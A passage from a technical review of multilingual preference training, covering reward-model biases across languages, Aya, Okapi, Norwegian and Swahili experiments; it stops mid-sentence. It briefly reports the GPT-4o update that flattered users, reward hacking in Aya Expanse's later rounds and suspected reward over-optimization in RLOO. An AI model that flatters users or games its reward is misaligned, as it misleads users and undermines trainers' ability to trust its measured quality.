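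The two translated tests seem to contradict each other only on reasoning. Gureja and colleagues found their smallest drop there, while Hong's English-trained Llama model fell from 95.5% to between 72% and 79%. Hong's test set is probably the cause. ArmoRM, a reward model by other researchers, also lost 19 to 24 points on Hong's translated reasoning questions, whereas the two classifiers in Gureja's table lost 5 and 7. Gureja and colleagues had removed programming questions that translate badly, but Hong and colleagues do not describe a similar step.

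Translation quality affected the other tasks as well. When Gureja and colleagues replaced Google Translate with a weaker translation program, accuracy fell by another 1 to 3 points. Some of the gap between English and other languages may therefore come from awkward translations rather than the reward models. Native speakers of Hindi, Indonesian and Spanish initially agreed with the translated labels in 80% to 87% of the cases they checked. Agreement rose to between 94% and 98% after the researchers cleaned up the data and discussed disagreements with the speakers.

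Accuracy also tended to be higher in languages with more text available. Averaged over all the models, it was highest in Portuguese, at 68.7%, and lowest in Arabic, at 62.8%. The gap could be much wider for a single model. A 13-billion-parameter classifier from Tülu's developers scored about 75% in German, Spanish and Portuguese, but only 56% to 58% in Hindi, Greek, Hebrew and Persian, not far above guessing.

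Gureja and colleagues class all their languages as medium- or high-resource and put Hindi in the high-resource group, but Hindi is low-resource by the amount of text in GPT-3's pretraining data. None of the three studies includes Swahili or any other African language except Arabic, and Wu and colleagues warn that their own results may not hold for languages with less data. The fall toward 50% in Hindi is therefore only indirect evidence of how an English-centered reward model would perform in Swahili.

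A high score on such a test doesn't guarantee a better policy either. Wu's less accurate reward models led to better summaries, and Ryan and colleagues found that a reward model's strong preferences for some countries over others hardly affected the policy. Gureja and colleagues trained no policies, so the practical effect of the drop they measured is unknown.

### Higher scores in languages with less text

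Accuracy within one language also does not capture score differences between languages. In 2026, Zhou and colleagues found that four reward models gave English the lowest average scores and Greek the highest. They also asked four chat models to grade each answer from 1 to 5. On average, the same answers received 3.71 in Hindi, 3.25 in English and 3.20 in Italian. The language of the grading instructions changed with that of the answers, which may have contributed to these differences. Two newer judges, GPT-4.1-mini and Qwen3-32B, showed the same pattern, with gaps of 0.55 to 1.28 points between the highest- and lowest-scoring languages.

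The reward models generally gave higher average scores to languages with a smaller share of the web's text. The rank correlation was −0.81, where −1 would mean that the scores rose in exact order from the language with the most text to the one with the least. The translations came from M-RewardBench. Zhou and colleagues describe them as professional, but Gureja and colleagues made them with Google Translate and human checks. Only the English text was original, which may explain part of English's low rank, but not the differences among the other languages.

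Zhou and colleagues suspect that uncertainty raises the scores. A model that is unsure what good Hindi looks like might apply a looser standard to it. As a measure of uncertainty, they used the total surprise of a language model at the answer's tokens $t_1,\dots,t_T$, given the instruction $c$:

$$\mathrm{NLL}=-\sum_{j=1}^{T}\log P(t_j\mid t_1,\dots,t_{j-1},c)$$

Languages with higher totals tended to have higher scores. The rank correlation was 0.81 for the reward models together and 0.35 to 0.67 for each one separately.

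This measure can be higher in one language simply because the text takes more tokens. For one of the Llama-based reward models, the total was 2.6 times as high in Hebrew as in English, but the average per token was nearly the same, at 34.0 and 33.5. Those averages are also implausibly high, since a model guessing at random among Llama 3.1's roughly 128,000 tokens would average only 11.8. Other measures, such as how much a judge's repeated assessments of an answer differed in meaning, also correlated with scores across languages (0.43 to 0.73), so the evidence for a link does not rest on the totals alone.

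But within a single language, the link often disappeared or reversed. On difficult chat questions, higher surprise went with higher scores in all 23 languages for one reward model, and with lower scores in all 23 for another. Zhou and colleagues conclude that uncertainty cannot be the whole explanation and that the language itself has an effect.

### Generous scores or compressed ones

Zhou and colleagues averaged the scores of only the worse answer in each pair, which suggests another possible explanation. If a reward model detects faults less reliably in Hindi than in English, it will score bad Hindi answers too high, even if it doesn't overrate Hindi answers in general. It might also miss some strengths of good Hindi answers and score them too low.

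A reward model might give a good answer 2 and a bad one −2 in English, but 1 and −1 in Hindi. It would rank both pairs correctly, but the bad answer would score higher in Hindi than in English, as Zhou and colleagues found, and the good answer would score lower. Scores did vary less in Hindi and Persian than in English, and accuracy was lower in some of the languages with high scores. One reward model ranked 99% of chat pairs correctly in English but only 74% in Hebrew. The average scores of the better answers would show which explanation is right, but the paper does not report them.

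This difference affects which language a policy learns to use when it can answer a Swedish prompt in either Swedish or English. If the reward model gives Swedish answers a bonus regardless of quality, reinforcement learning pushes the policy toward Swedish. If it instead scores Swedish answers within a narrower range, the best English answers score higher than the best Swedish ones, and the policy moves toward English. Zhou's results are compatible with both, so they don't show which language InstructGPT's reward model favored.

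### When a shift affects training

If a reward model adds the same bonus to every answer to a prompt, it doesn't change their ranking. Accuracy tests therefore don't detect the bonus, and it could not have affected which of four answers Hong chose as the best and worst.

How a reward model treats the language of an answer matters when a prompt has answers in both Swedish and English, but none of the four studies tested such mixed sets. Gureja instructed prompted judges to check that the answers were in the right language, but a classifier receives no instructions. In Wu's experiments, the models were unlikely to switch languages because the instructions named the language and the supervised models had trained on examples in it.

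Using the same score cutoff for every language is a problem even when each prompt has answers in only one language. A developer might use a reward model with a cutoff to block unsafe answers or select training data. At a single cutoff, one of Zhou's reward models accepted 23% of the weaker answers to safety prompts in English and 67% in Ukrainian, although it ranked 93% of the English pairs and 87% of the Ukrainian pairs correctly. If the developer started with equal numbers of these weaker answers in each language, the filtered data would contain almost three times as many in Ukrainian as in English.

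Suppose a reward model's scores for Hindi answers fall in a narrower range than its scores for English ones. A high cutoff, meant to keep only excellent answers, would then let through many English answers and few Hindi ones, making the resulting data more English than the original. Choosing the best answers within each language avoids this, as long as the developer can identify the language correctly. It also guarantees each language a share of the data regardless of how good its answers are.

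### Ratings from users

Rewards can also come from ChatGPT's users, who can rate answers thumbs-up or thumbs-down. In a May 2025 post on the GPT-4o update that flattered users, OpenAI said the update had added these ratings as a reward signal. It wrote that a thumbs-down usually means something went wrong, but that users sometimes favor agreeable answers. Together with other changes, the new signal had weakened the main reward signal, which had limited flattery. OpenAI began withdrawing the update on April 28, three days after completing its release.

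The post does not discuss languages. It also does not explain how OpenAI converts thumbs into rewards, so the following is only one way it could work. A thumb rates a single answer instead of comparing several. A reward model can learn from such ratings by treating its score $r$ as a prediction of whether the user will approve. With $z=1$ for a thumbs-up and $z=0$ for a thumbs-down, the usual loss is

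$$L=-z\log\sigma(r)-(1-z)\log\big(1-\sigma(r)\big)$$

If a share $p$ of users approve of a certain kind of answer, the loss is lowest when the score is $r=\log\frac{p}{1-p}$. This score has a fixed zero point, unlike one learned from rankings, and it depends on how readily people approve.

People in different countries may differ in how strictly they rate. Zhou and colleagues mention that 3.5 stars on Tabelog, a Japanese restaurant site, can mean an excellent restaurant, while 4.5 on Google Maps in the United States is ordinary. Suppose users approve of 80% of rated answers in English conversations and 70% in Swedish ones, only because Swedish users are stricter. The best scores, which are the log-odds of approval, are then 1.39 for English and 0.85 for Swedish, a gap of 0.54.

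The effect on the policy depends on whether the reward model attributes this gap to the Swedish prompts or to the Swedish answers. Switching to English would raise an answer's score only in the second case. When nearly all Swedish prompts in the data have Swedish answers, the ratings fit both cases equally well. With InstructGPT's KL penalty, a much smaller gap could have been enough to move most answers into English, though OpenAI's later settings may be quite different.

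OpenAI's usual checks might not reveal such a switch. Before releasing the GPT-4o update, it tested the model on a small number of users, and aggregate figures such as usage and thumbs-up and thumbs-down ratings seemed good. If 0.5% of those users wrote in Swedish, the overall approval rate would fall by at most half a percentage point even if none of them approved of the new model.

User ratings could also correct the problem. A Swedish speaker who gets an English answer can give it a thumbs-down, and even a few hundred such ratings would give the reward model direct evidence that people who write in Swedish want answers in Swedish.

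## Aya 23: preference training in one, five and 23 languages

InstructGPT's reinforcement learning used almost entirely English prompts. In *RLHF Can Speak Many Languages*, Dang, Kreutzer and colleagues (2024) tested how the results change when preference training covers more languages. They used the 8-billion-parameter version of Cohere's Aya 23, whose pretraining and SFT covered 23 languages, including Arabic, Greek, Hindi and Vietnamese. Aya 23 had received no preference training, so any difference between the versions they trained comes from that stage.

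### Where the comparisons came from

The researchers took about 50,000 English prompts from ShareGPT, a site where people share their ChatGPT conversations, and machine-translated them into the other 22 languages. They collected two answers to each prompt. Command, a mainly English Cohere model, answered the English prompt, and the researchers translated its answer. Command R+, a multilingual Cohere model, answered directly in the target language.

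Cohere's reward model chose the better answer in each pair, and it ranked the translated one lower 91% of the time. Earlier multilingual datasets had relied on translated answers, which tend to contain stilted wording known as translationese. The researchers intended the translated answers to rank lower so that a model trained on the pairs would learn to avoid such wording. But the translated answers also came from the weaker model, so it is unclear whether the model learns to avoid translationese or the weaker model's other faults.

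Only DPO used these pairs. For RLOO, Aya 23 generated two answers to each prompt, and the same reward model scored them.

The researchers trained Aya 23 with each method on four sets of prompts:

| Languages | Prompts per language | Total |
|---|---|---|
| English | 50,000 | 50,000 |
| English, German, Portuguese, Turkish, Vietnamese | 10,000 | 50,000 |
| All 23 | about 2,200 | 50,000 |
| All 23 | 10,000 | 230,000 |

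To check the reward model, the researchers compared its choices with those of GPT-4 Turbo on other answers by Command and Command R+. The two agreed 87.9% of the time in English and 87.3% on average across the 23 languages. Agreement was easier to reach because one answer in each pair was usually much better. If each had independently picked the Command R+ answer 91% of the time, they would have agreed in about 84% of cases ($0.91^2+0.09^2$). In RLOO, the reward model has to choose between two answers by the same model, which is probably harder.

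### Win rates below 50%

GPT-4 Turbo also judged the final results, comparing each new version's answers with those of the original Aya 23 on 200 prompts per language. It could declare a tie. The prompts came from Dolly, a public collection of instructions. They were machine-translated from English into the other languages, and professionals had corrected the translations in five of them. The table shows the percentage of comparisons that each new version won and lost, averaged over all 23 languages.

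| Training data | DPO, won | DPO, lost | RLOO, won | RLOO, lost |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| English | 43.3 | 40.6 | 46.4 | 38.9 |
| Five languages | 43.8 | 39.1 | 54.4 | 35.8 |
| 23 languages, 50,000 prompts | 47.0 | 37.1 | 54.0 | 38.0 |
| 23 languages, 230,000 prompts | 50.2 | 39.0 | 53.4 | 37.0 |

A win rate below 50% can still be an improvement, because ties count as neither wins nor losses. The English-only RLOO model won 46.4% of its comparisons with Aya 23, lost 38.9% and tied 14.7%, so it won about 54% of the comparisons that had a winner. The five-language RLOO model, which has the highest win rate in the table, won 54.4% of all comparisons and 60% of those that had a winner.

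With RLOO, the model trained on 230,000 prompts in all 23 languages had a win rate 7.0 points higher than the English-only model. Its loss rate was only 1.9 points lower, and the rest of the increase came from fewer ties. Training on 50,000 prompts in 23 languages worked about as well, so the larger dataset was not the reason for the improvement.

The differences among the three multilingual RLOO models are too small to rank them. With 4,600 comparisons per model, the margin of error is at least 1.4 points, and probably more because the prompts are the same 200 translated into different languages. On this test, adding four languages to English helped, but adding another 18 brought no clear gain.

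The additional languages improved summaries more. In 15 languages, RLOO's win rate against the original Aya 23 was 58.0% with English data alone, 65.1% with five languages and 70.7% with all 23 languages and the same number of prompts.

Training on more languages may also have improved English when the method was RLOO. The RLOO model won 47.5% of English comparisons after training only on English and 53.0% after training on 50,000 prompts in 23 languages, of which only about 2,200 were in English. With DPO, the same change in training data lowered the win rate from 52.0% to 44.5%, and Dang and colleagues conclude that DPO is more prone to interference between languages. But the English test had only 200 prompts, so each win rate has a margin of error of about 7 points and either difference could be chance.

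### Languages absent from preference training

To measure cross-lingual transfer, the researchers averaged results over only the languages missing from each model's preference data, which were 22 languages for the English-only models and 18 for the five-language models.

| Preference data | Method | Won | Lost |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | DPO | 42.9 | 40.9 |
| English | RLOO | 46.3 | 39.3 |
| Five languages | DPO | 43.3 | 39.5 |
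| Five languages | RLOO | 54.9 | 35.5 |

English-only RLOO clearly improved answers in other languages, while the gain from English-only DPO was small enough to be due to chance. With preference data in five languages, RLOO did as well in the 18 languages not in that data as it did on average across all 23. The paper's introduction gives RLOO's advantage over DPO in languages without preference data as up to 8.3 points, but in the results it is 3.4 points with English data and 11.6 with five languages.

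These languages were missing only from preference training. Aya 23 had already learned them in pretraining and SFT, so the experiment doesn't show that preference training can improve a model's performance in a language it has barely learned.

In Marchisio and colleagues' Command R experiment, English preference tuning after English SFT made the model answer in the wrong language more often. Aya 23's multilingual SFT may explain why English-only preference training helped it. Command R also stayed in the right language when its SFT data was multilingual, but Cohere did not follow that with English-only preference tuning. GPT-4 Turbo's instructions began with the rule that answers should be in the requested language, so frequent switches to English would probably have lowered Aya 23's win rates.

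### When more training made RLOO worse

DPO improved when the 23-language dataset grew from 50,000 to 230,000 prompts, but RLOO did not. On the larger dataset, the RLOO model got much worse after half a pass through the data, so the researchers report results from an earlier version. They suspect over-optimization, possibly because the reward model is easier to exploit in some languages than in others.

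A simpler explanation is the length of training. Half a pass through 230,000 prompts is 115,000 prompts, while the smaller runs stopped after two passes through 50,000, or 100,000 in total. They might also have deteriorated if they had continued. The smaller 23-language run didn't decline, which suggests that the number of languages was not enough to cause the deterioration. The researchers could have tested the effect of training length by training the English-only model for longer.

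### What the judge's preferences measure

All the win rates are based on GPT-4 Turbo's judgments. Dang and colleagues cite earlier work in which such judgments correlated closely with people's in several languages. But in Wu and colleagues' Spanish dialogue experiment, people chose the improved answers less often than the model judges did. The reward model and GPT-4 Turbo may also both favor qualities that people don't value. RLOO would then train Aya 23 to produce those qualities, raising its win rate without benefiting users.

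GPT-4 tends to favor longer answers, which is one such preference. On summaries, the original model averaged 138 tokens, the best RLOO model 171 and the best DPO model 234. RLOO won more comparisons than DPO with shorter summaries, so length does not explain that advantage, though it may explain a little of RLOO's advantage over the original model.

Preference training hardly changed Aya 23's score on multiple-choice exam questions in 15 languages, which was 48.2% beforehand, 48.5% after DPO and 48.0% after RLOO. On grade-school mathematics in seven languages, its score fell from 36.6% to 36.1% with DPO and 35.1% with RLOO. These losses are much smaller than those plain PPO caused in InstructGPT.

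The researchers also compared Aya 23 with other companies' models, including the tuned 8-billion-parameter Llama 3. The RLOO model trained on the most data won 72.4% of comparisons with Llama 3, but the original Aya 23 had already won 66.6%, so most of the lead came from before preference training. The RLOO model won 89.0% of comparisons in Korean and 87.0% in Japanese, but only 46.0% in French and 37.5% in English. Marchisio and colleagues found that the larger version of Llama 3 often answered Korean and Japanese prompts in English, and the judge's instructions favored answers in the right language. The win rates in these two languages may therefore partly reflect Llama 3's language confusion.

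Translation also limits the results. The training prompts came from ShareGPT, whose users are disproportionately from Western countries, and the Dolly test set leaves out questions that depend on a particular culture or place. A model could do well on this test and still give poor answers to questions that Turkish or Vietnamese users commonly ask.

### Okapi: one model for each language

In the earlier *Okapi* project, Lai, Nguyen and colleagues (2023) ran all three InstructGPT stages in 26 languages other than English, with ChatGPT in place of the labelers. They trained a separate model for each language, starting from the 7-billion-parameter versions of BLOOM and of LLaMA where it supported the language.

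The researchers began with 158,000 English instructions and answers. About a third came from Alpaca, a public dataset generated by text-davinci-003, and they generated the rest in a similar way. ChatGPT then translated everything into the 26 languages. For RLHF, they used 52,000 of the translated examples for SFT and 42,000 of the instructions to collect rankings. The SFT model wrote four answers to each of these instructions, and ChatGPT translated the answers back into English and ranked them. PPO used the remaining 64,000 instructions.

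ChatGPT's rankings were supposed to reflect how natural each answer was, but it ranked English translations, which could hide clumsy grammar in the original answers. The same could happen when InstructGPT's labelers used a translation service.

For comparison, the researchers trained SFT-only models on all 158,000 examples. The table shows BLOOM's scores on three multiple-choice tests, with the SFT-only score first and the RLHF score second. A high-resource language makes up more than 1% of Common Crawl, a medium-resource language 0.1% to 1%, and a low-resource language less than 0.1%.

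| Test | High-resource | Medium-resource | Low-resource |
|---|---|---|---|
| ARC (school science) | 32.3 → 34.0 | 28.0 → 29.8 | 24.7 → 25.6 |
| HellaSwag (choosing a continuation) | 44.5 → 46.6 | 36.9 → 38.9 | 31.2 → 32.3 |
| MMLU (exam questions) | 26.9 → 27.5 | 26.7 → 27.1 | 26.1 → 26.1 |

RLHF added about 2 points on ARC and HellaSwag in high- and medium-resource languages, but only about 1 point in low-resource ones (Bengali, Kannada, Malayalam, Marathi, Nepali, Tamil and Telugu). The low-resource results on ARC and all the MMLU results are close to the roughly 25% that random guessing would score on these tests, so only HellaSwag allows a useful comparison of the three groups. Its results suggest that RLHF helped less in low-resource languages, perhaps because BLOOM was not good enough at them to write answers worth ranking.

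A stronger base model made RLHF more useful in some languages. BLOOM, which does not support Croatian, scored 24.1% on ARC in that language after RLHF. RLHF raised LLaMA's Croatian scores from 33.8% to 35.9% on ARC and from 42.4% to 45.2% on HellaSwag.

Dang and colleagues note that multilingual models without preference training, including Aya 23, have outperformed Okapi's models. They suspect that Okapi's translated data caused this. But Okapi also used different base models and trained each language separately, so the comparison can't confirm the cause. Researchers still use Okapi's data, including in *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* (2026), so any faults in its translations or rankings can affect newer work.

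Fourteen of Aya 23's languages appear in Okapi's list, and none is in its low-resource category. Hindi, which has the smallest share of Common Crawl among the 14 (0.16%), benefited most from the largest RLOO run, with 62.0% wins and 26.0% losses. French benefited least, with 49.5% wins and 42.5% losses. The gains were therefore not limited to the languages with the most text, but the experiment did not include Swahili or any language with similarly little text.

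### Aya Expanse

Cohere used preference training again for its next models, which cover the same 23 languages. Dang, Singh and colleagues (2024) report in *Aya Expanse* that DPO on existing answers followed by DPO on the model's own new answers worked better than either alone. In the second phase, the model wrote several answers to each prompt, a reward model ranked them, and DPO trained the model on the resulting pairs. Cohere repeated this three times. Further rounds improved the model little and sometimes led to reward hacking, in which the model raises its score without giving better answers.

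The report gives the 8-billion-parameter model's win rate against Google's Gemma 2 9B after each stage of training:

| Model or stage | Win rate |
|---|---|
| Aya 23 | 39.1% |
| Aya Expanse after SFT on the best answers from several models | 48.2% |
| After merging models | 53.3% |
| After preference training | 60.4% |

Merging means averaging the parameters of separately trained models. Cohere also merged models during preference training, so the last 7.1 points may not come from the preference data alone. The new SFT data and the first round of merging together added twice as many points.

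Aya Expanse's win rate against Gemma 2 was 9.3 points higher when Cohere used the smaller GPT-4o mini as the judge instead of GPT-4o, a bigger difference than the entire preference stage made. Cohere therefore reported the GPT-4o results, which are the ones in the table. The test prompts were again machine translations. Aya Expanse had a higher win rate than Gemma 2 but did worse on a test of knowledge, scoring 53.7% on exam questions in 23 languages compared with Gemma 2's 62.6%.

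### Tiny Aya

In March 2026, Cohere extended the series to languages with much less text. In *Tiny Aya*, Salamanca, Abagyan and colleagues (2026) describe a 3.35-billion-parameter model pretrained on 70 languages, including Swedish, Croatian, Swahili, Hausa and Yoruba. They acknowledge that translated prompts keep an English-centered view of the world and neglect local culture, so they used language models to rewrite some prompts with more natural wording and local references. For part of the data, three models answered each prompt, and one of them combined the best parts into a single answer.

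Salamanca and colleagues report that Tiny Aya stayed in the language of the prompt more consistently than similar-sized models. It also translated better than Gemma 3 4B in 46 of 55 languages. Cohere had changed the tokenizer, the pretraining data and the SFT data, so these results don't measure the effect of preference training.

A later outside test was less favorable for languages with little data. *Assessing the Impact of Language Disparity on Multilingual Linguistic Ability* (2026) compared Tiny Aya with other models of up to 9 billion parameters. Tiny Aya did much better in the highest-resource languages than in the rest, and underperformed in low- and mid-resource languages. Some of the other models were more than twice its size, which may explain part of the difference.

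Researchers have since trained versions of Tiny Aya that reason before answering. *Building Multilingual Bridges* (2026) reports that one of them, L2-Thinker, reasoned in the target language in more than 93% of cases on every test, including in languages missing from its reasoning data. This training was more reliable than prompting another model, Qwen3.5-4B, to use the target language. Cohere also released a version that reasons in English. Its training data covers 44 other languages, but all the reasoning in that data is in English, according to Cohere Labs' *Model Card for Tiny Aya En-Thinker*.

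## Norwegian, Swahili and other languages with little preference data

Aya 23 had already had supervised fine-tuning in all 23 of its languages before Dang and colleagues began preference training. Most languages have no human comparisons and few instructions answered by native speakers, so developers usually machine-translate English examples. Since 2025, several research groups have tried using only English feedback, the model's own answers or a few comparisons.

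### Training on the model's own Norwegian

In *Fluent Alignment with Disfluent Judges* (2025), Samuel, Øvrelid and colleagues avoided translated answers altogether. They worked with Bokmål, the more common written form of Norwegian, which has enough text for pretraining but no instruction dataset with answers written by native speakers.

The researchers started from NorMistral, an 11-billion-parameter base model made by further pretraining Mistral Nemo on Norwegian text. One pass of SFT on 1,000 English conversations taught it the chat format. The reinforcement learning then used Norwegian translations of English prompts. In each step, the policy generated eight answers to each of 128 prompts, and a judge scored every answer from 1 to 10. The judge was the tuned version of Mistral Nemo, which was also given a human-written answer to the original English prompt. The researchers turned these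 scores into advantages as in DeepSeek's GRPO. The only Norwegian answers the policy trained on were those it had generated itself.

The judge was instructed to penalize the policy heavily for answering a Norwegian prompt in English. The short English SFT had made such answers more likely, but within about 50 steps the policy answered consistently in Norwegian.

### Why translated answers can damage fluency

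Machine translations often follow the English too closely, for example by writing "gjøre en forskjell" for "make a difference". SFT raises the probability of every token in an example, including those in such phrases. Suppose a base model uses a literal translation 2% of the time and natural wording otherwise, while the translated examples use the literal wording half the time. The SFT loss is lowest when the model also uses the literal wording half the time.

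In reinforcement learning, the average update for a prompt $x$ is

$$\sum_y \pi_\phi(y\mid x)\,A(x,y)\,\nabla_\phi\log\pi_\phi(y\mid x)$$

Here $A(x,y)$ is the advantage of answer $y$, and the last factor is the change in the parameters that makes $y$ more likely. An answer that the policy almost never produces has almost no effect because of the first factor. If the judge scores natural and literal wording equally, training does not systematically move the literal wording away from 2%.

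This protection depends on which answers the judge scores higher. If it scored literal translations slightly higher, reinforcement learning could still make them common, because it amplifies small differences in reward. Samuel and colleagues expected that a judge that understood Norwegian could reward the right answers even if it wrote the language poorly.

### Ratings by five native speakers

To test this, Samuel and colleagues had five students, all native speakers, compare three models' answers to 100 prompts. The first model was the one trained with reinforcement learning. The second started from the same English SFT model and then had further SFT on Norwegian translations of the same dataset, including the answers. The third was Mistral Nemo, the judge. The students rated only the language, ignoring accuracy and completeness. The table shows how often the model in each row won, counting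 a tie as half a win.

| Model | Against reinforcement learning | Against translated SFT | Against Mistral Nemo |
|---|---|---|---|
| Reinforcement learning | – | 67.5% | 91.8% |
| Translated SFT | 32.5% | – | 87.5% |
| Mistral Nemo | 8.2% | 12.5% | – |

The policy wrote much better Norwegian than its own judge. Its lead over translated SFT was smaller, with roughly 51 wins, 16 losses and ties in about a third of comparisons, but still too large to be chance. Both the policy and translated SFT were very fluent, and most of the difference came from occasional phrases that sounded translated.

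For further experiments, the researchers trained a scorer on corrected student essays and on Norwegian sentences translated into English and back. When the students preferred one answer, the scorer agreed with them 85.5% of the time. The researchers then repeated the training with eight different judges, whose own fluency scores ranged from 39% to 84%. All eight resulting policies scored between 92% and 94% for fluency, and the correlation between the judge's fluency and the policy's was only 0.07.

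Even a small amount of translated text seemed to reduce fluency. When the researchers translated the 1,000 conversations used for the first SFT stage, the final fluency score fell from 94.2% to 91.0%. But training for four passes on the English originals also lowered it, to 92.8%, so part of the drop may come from how strongly SFT changes the model. The scorer had also been trained specifically to give back-translated text lower scores, and the students did not rate these versions.

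The experiment does not include SFT on the model's own answers or on answers by Norwegian writers. It therefore shows that this method beats SFT on translations, but not how much of the advantage comes from the source of the answers and how much from reinforcement learning.

### A reward from English preference tuning

Yang, Wu and colleagues (2025), in *Implicit Cross-Lingual Rewarding for Efficient Multilingual Preference Alignment*, did without a separate judge. They took a version of Llama 3 8B that had gone through SFT and DPO in English, and scored answers in other languages with the reward that DPO implies:

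$$R(x,y)=\beta\log\frac{\pi_\theta(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}{\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}(y\mid x_{\mathrm{en}})}-\alpha|y|$$

Here $\pi_\theta$ is the preference-tuned model, $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ is the SFT model before DPO, and $\alpha|y|$ is a length penalty. If the answer $y$ is in Swahili, for example, $x_{\mathrm{en}}$ is the English version of the prompt with an added instruction to answer only in Swahili.

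The reward measures how much preference tuning changed an answer's probability, not how probable the answer is. Suppose English preference tuning raised the log-probability of one Swahili answer from −120 to −110 and that of another from −105 to −100. Before the length penalty, the first answer gets a reward of $10\beta$ and the second gets $5\beta$, although the second is still far more likely.

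One round of training begins with 3,000 prompts that the researchers translated from English. The model writes ten answers to each prompt in each language, and the formula scores them. The highest- and lowest-scoring answers in each language form a pair, which is matched with the prompt in that language. The model then trains on these pairs with DPO and an added SFT loss on the higher-scoring answer. In the next round, the new model writes the answers and replaces $\pi_\theta$, while $\pi_{\mathrm{ref}}$ stays the same.

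The table shows win rates against GPT-4 Turbo, with GPT-4 as the judge.

| Language | Before | After one round | After two rounds |
|---|---|---|---|
| English | 17.4% | 24.5% | 32.1% |
| Thai | 14.2% | 27.8% | 29.6% |
| Bengali | 4.4% | 10.2% | 14.1% |
| Swahili | 3.4% | 5.0% | 6.3% |

Swahili improved the least and still lost about 94% of comparisons. Its low starting point does not fully explain this, because Bengali started only one point higher and gained more than three times as much.

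Longer answers may account for part of these gains. In a separate run with English, Spanish, Russian, German and French, answers grew by a third over two rounds. The average win rate rose by 12.7 points, but the length-adjusted rate rose by only 6.0. Yang and colleagues give no length-adjusted figures for Thai, Bengali or Swahili.

The researchers also checked how often GPT-4o agreed with the reward, using 100 pairs per language. It agreed on 71% of pairs in English and 61% to 69% in the other four European languages. When the prompt was in the same language as the answer, agreement outside English fell to between 54% and 57%. When the researchers translated the answers into English before scoring them, agreement was no better than chance.

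English prompts probably work better because the model learned its preferences from them. The added instruction may also help, since Marchisio and colleagues found that English preference tuning made Command R better at using a language named in the prompt. There was no such check in Bengali, Swahili or Thai, where the model knows less and its reward is probably less accurate.

### A better starting point for 100 comparisons

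Even a rare language might have a few speakers who can compare answers. *Meta-Learning Preferences for Multilingual LLM Alignment* describes a way for a model to learn more from 100 such comparisons by first training it on other languages.

Ordinary multilingual training looks for parameters that work well in all the training languages at once. Meta-learning looks for parameters that work well after a small amount of further training in any one of them. If $L_\tau$ is the preference loss in language $\tau$ and $\omega$ stands for the starting parameters, it minimizes the average over languages of

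$$L_\tau\big(\omega-\alpha\nabla L_\tau(\omega)\big)$$

The expression in parentheses is the model after one training step of size $\alpha$ in that language.

A made-up model with one parameter shows how meta-learning differs from ordinary training. Let the losses in two languages be $\tfrac12\omega^2$ and $2(\omega-1)^2$, so the best value is 0 for the first language and 1 for the second. Ordinary training on both settles at 0.8. With a step size of $\alpha=0.2$, one step from there leads to 0.64 for the first language and 0.96 for the second, with an average loss of 0.104. Meta-learning starts at 0.2, where one step leads to 0.16 and 0.84, and the average loss is 0.032. It starts closer to the first language's best value because each step covers more of the distance to the second's. The researchers used an approximation of this objective that required less computation in their experiments.

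Most of the DPO experiments used 12,000 comparisons in each of four Romance languages for meta-training, then 100 in the target language for training. The comparisons came from Okapi. One baseline was ordinary DPO on the same 100 comparisons. Another, multitask training, used the same multilingual data and 100 comparisons but left out the inner step ($\alpha=0$). A third used GPT-4o to translate prompts and answers into a high-resource language such as French and back.

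A separate reward model compared each trained model's answers to 1,000 prompts with those of the original model. These are the win rates for Gemma 3 with 270 million parameters:

| Target language | Meta-learning | Multitask | DPO only |
|---|---|---|---|
| Arabic | 75.4% | 61.1% | 53.7% |
| Indonesian | 76.9% | 63.6% | 49.0% |
| Kannada | 78.4% | 57.4% | 59.3% |
| Malayalam | 65.0% | 57.3% | 54.0% |
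| Slovak | 79.7% | 70.0% | 64.0% |

The reported improvements reach 33.4%. This matches the percentage-point gap for Indonesian with RLHF rather than DPO, where the meta-learned model won 82.1% of comparisons and the model with standard RLHF won 48.7%.

The gains were much smaller with BLOOM, which has 7.1 billion parameters. In French, Catalan and Romanian, meta-learning beat ordinary DPO by 5 to 8 points and multitask training by only 1 to 5. With 40,000 target-language comparisons instead of 100, multitask training did better than meta-learning in all three languages.

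Meta-training on related languages was not clearly better than meta-training on unrelated ones. For French, meta-training on Vietnamese, Indonesian, Arabic and Hindi worked about as well as meta-training on Romance languages. Shaham and colleagues had found something similar for instruction tuning.

A high win rate in these tests does not mean the answers are good. In one published example, the original Gemma answered a Romanian request for marketing strategies in English, while the meta-learned model answered mostly in Romanian, but with broken grammar and repetition. A model may therefore beat the original by doing little more than answering in the right language. The reward model that measured the win rates also probably learned little about grammar, because it was trained on Okapi's rankings, which ChatGPT produced after translating the answers into English.

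### When DPO makes Swahili and Bengali worse

Preference training can also do harm. In *Language Chain in Alignment*, Lee, Kim and colleagues (2026) tuned three models on English comparisons and GPT-5 translations of them. They used 3,000 comparisons per language and kept a tenth of these for testing. Their standard method combined SFT on the better answers with DPO on the pairs. They also introduced cross-lingual ranking preference optimization (CRPO).

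The table shows how often each method's answers beat those of a model trained with SFT alone, as judged by GPT-5 on 805 questions. A score below 50% means the preference training made the model worse.

| Model | Indonesian, SFT and DPO | Indonesian, CRPO | Swahili, SFT and DPO | Swahili, CRPO | Bengali, SFT and DPO | Bengali, CRPO |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Llama 2 7B | 58.9 | 64.5 | 38.1 | 43.7 | 35.7 | 36.8 |
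| Llama 3 8B | 60.4 | 68.4 | 47.0 | 62.2 | 36.9 | 55.7 |
| Mistral 7B | 58.5 | 68.2 | 27.3 | 52.0 | 24.6 | 48.6 |

DPO improved all three models in Indonesian but made them worse in Bengali and Swahili, although Llama 3's decline in Swahili is small enough to be chance. Lee and colleagues attribute the declines to unstable training. They argue that if a model has only a weak grasp of a language, preference training changes its parameters too much, and isolated preference pairs in that language give it too little guidance.

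They did not measure how much the parameters changed, so this remains a hypothesis. However, their analysis of Llama 3 shows that SFT with DPO widened the gap between better and worse answers but made the better ones hardly more likely than SFT alone did. DPO can lower its loss just by making the worse answer less likely, which doesn't teach a model to write good Swahili.

Lee and colleagues also scored the Swahili answers to their test prompts with a separate reward model, and these scores support only some of the losses. Adding DPO lowered Mistral's average score from −0.67 to −1.52, in line with GPT-5's judgments. It raised Llama 3's average from −0.49 to −0.21, although GPT-5's judgments slightly favored the model without DPO.

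### Ranking Swahili and English answers together

CRPO gives the model four answers to each Swahili prompt and a fixed order for them. The good Swahili answer comes first, followed by the good English one, the bad Swahili one and the bad English one. With $s_i$ for the reward that DPO implies for answer $i$, the ranking loss is

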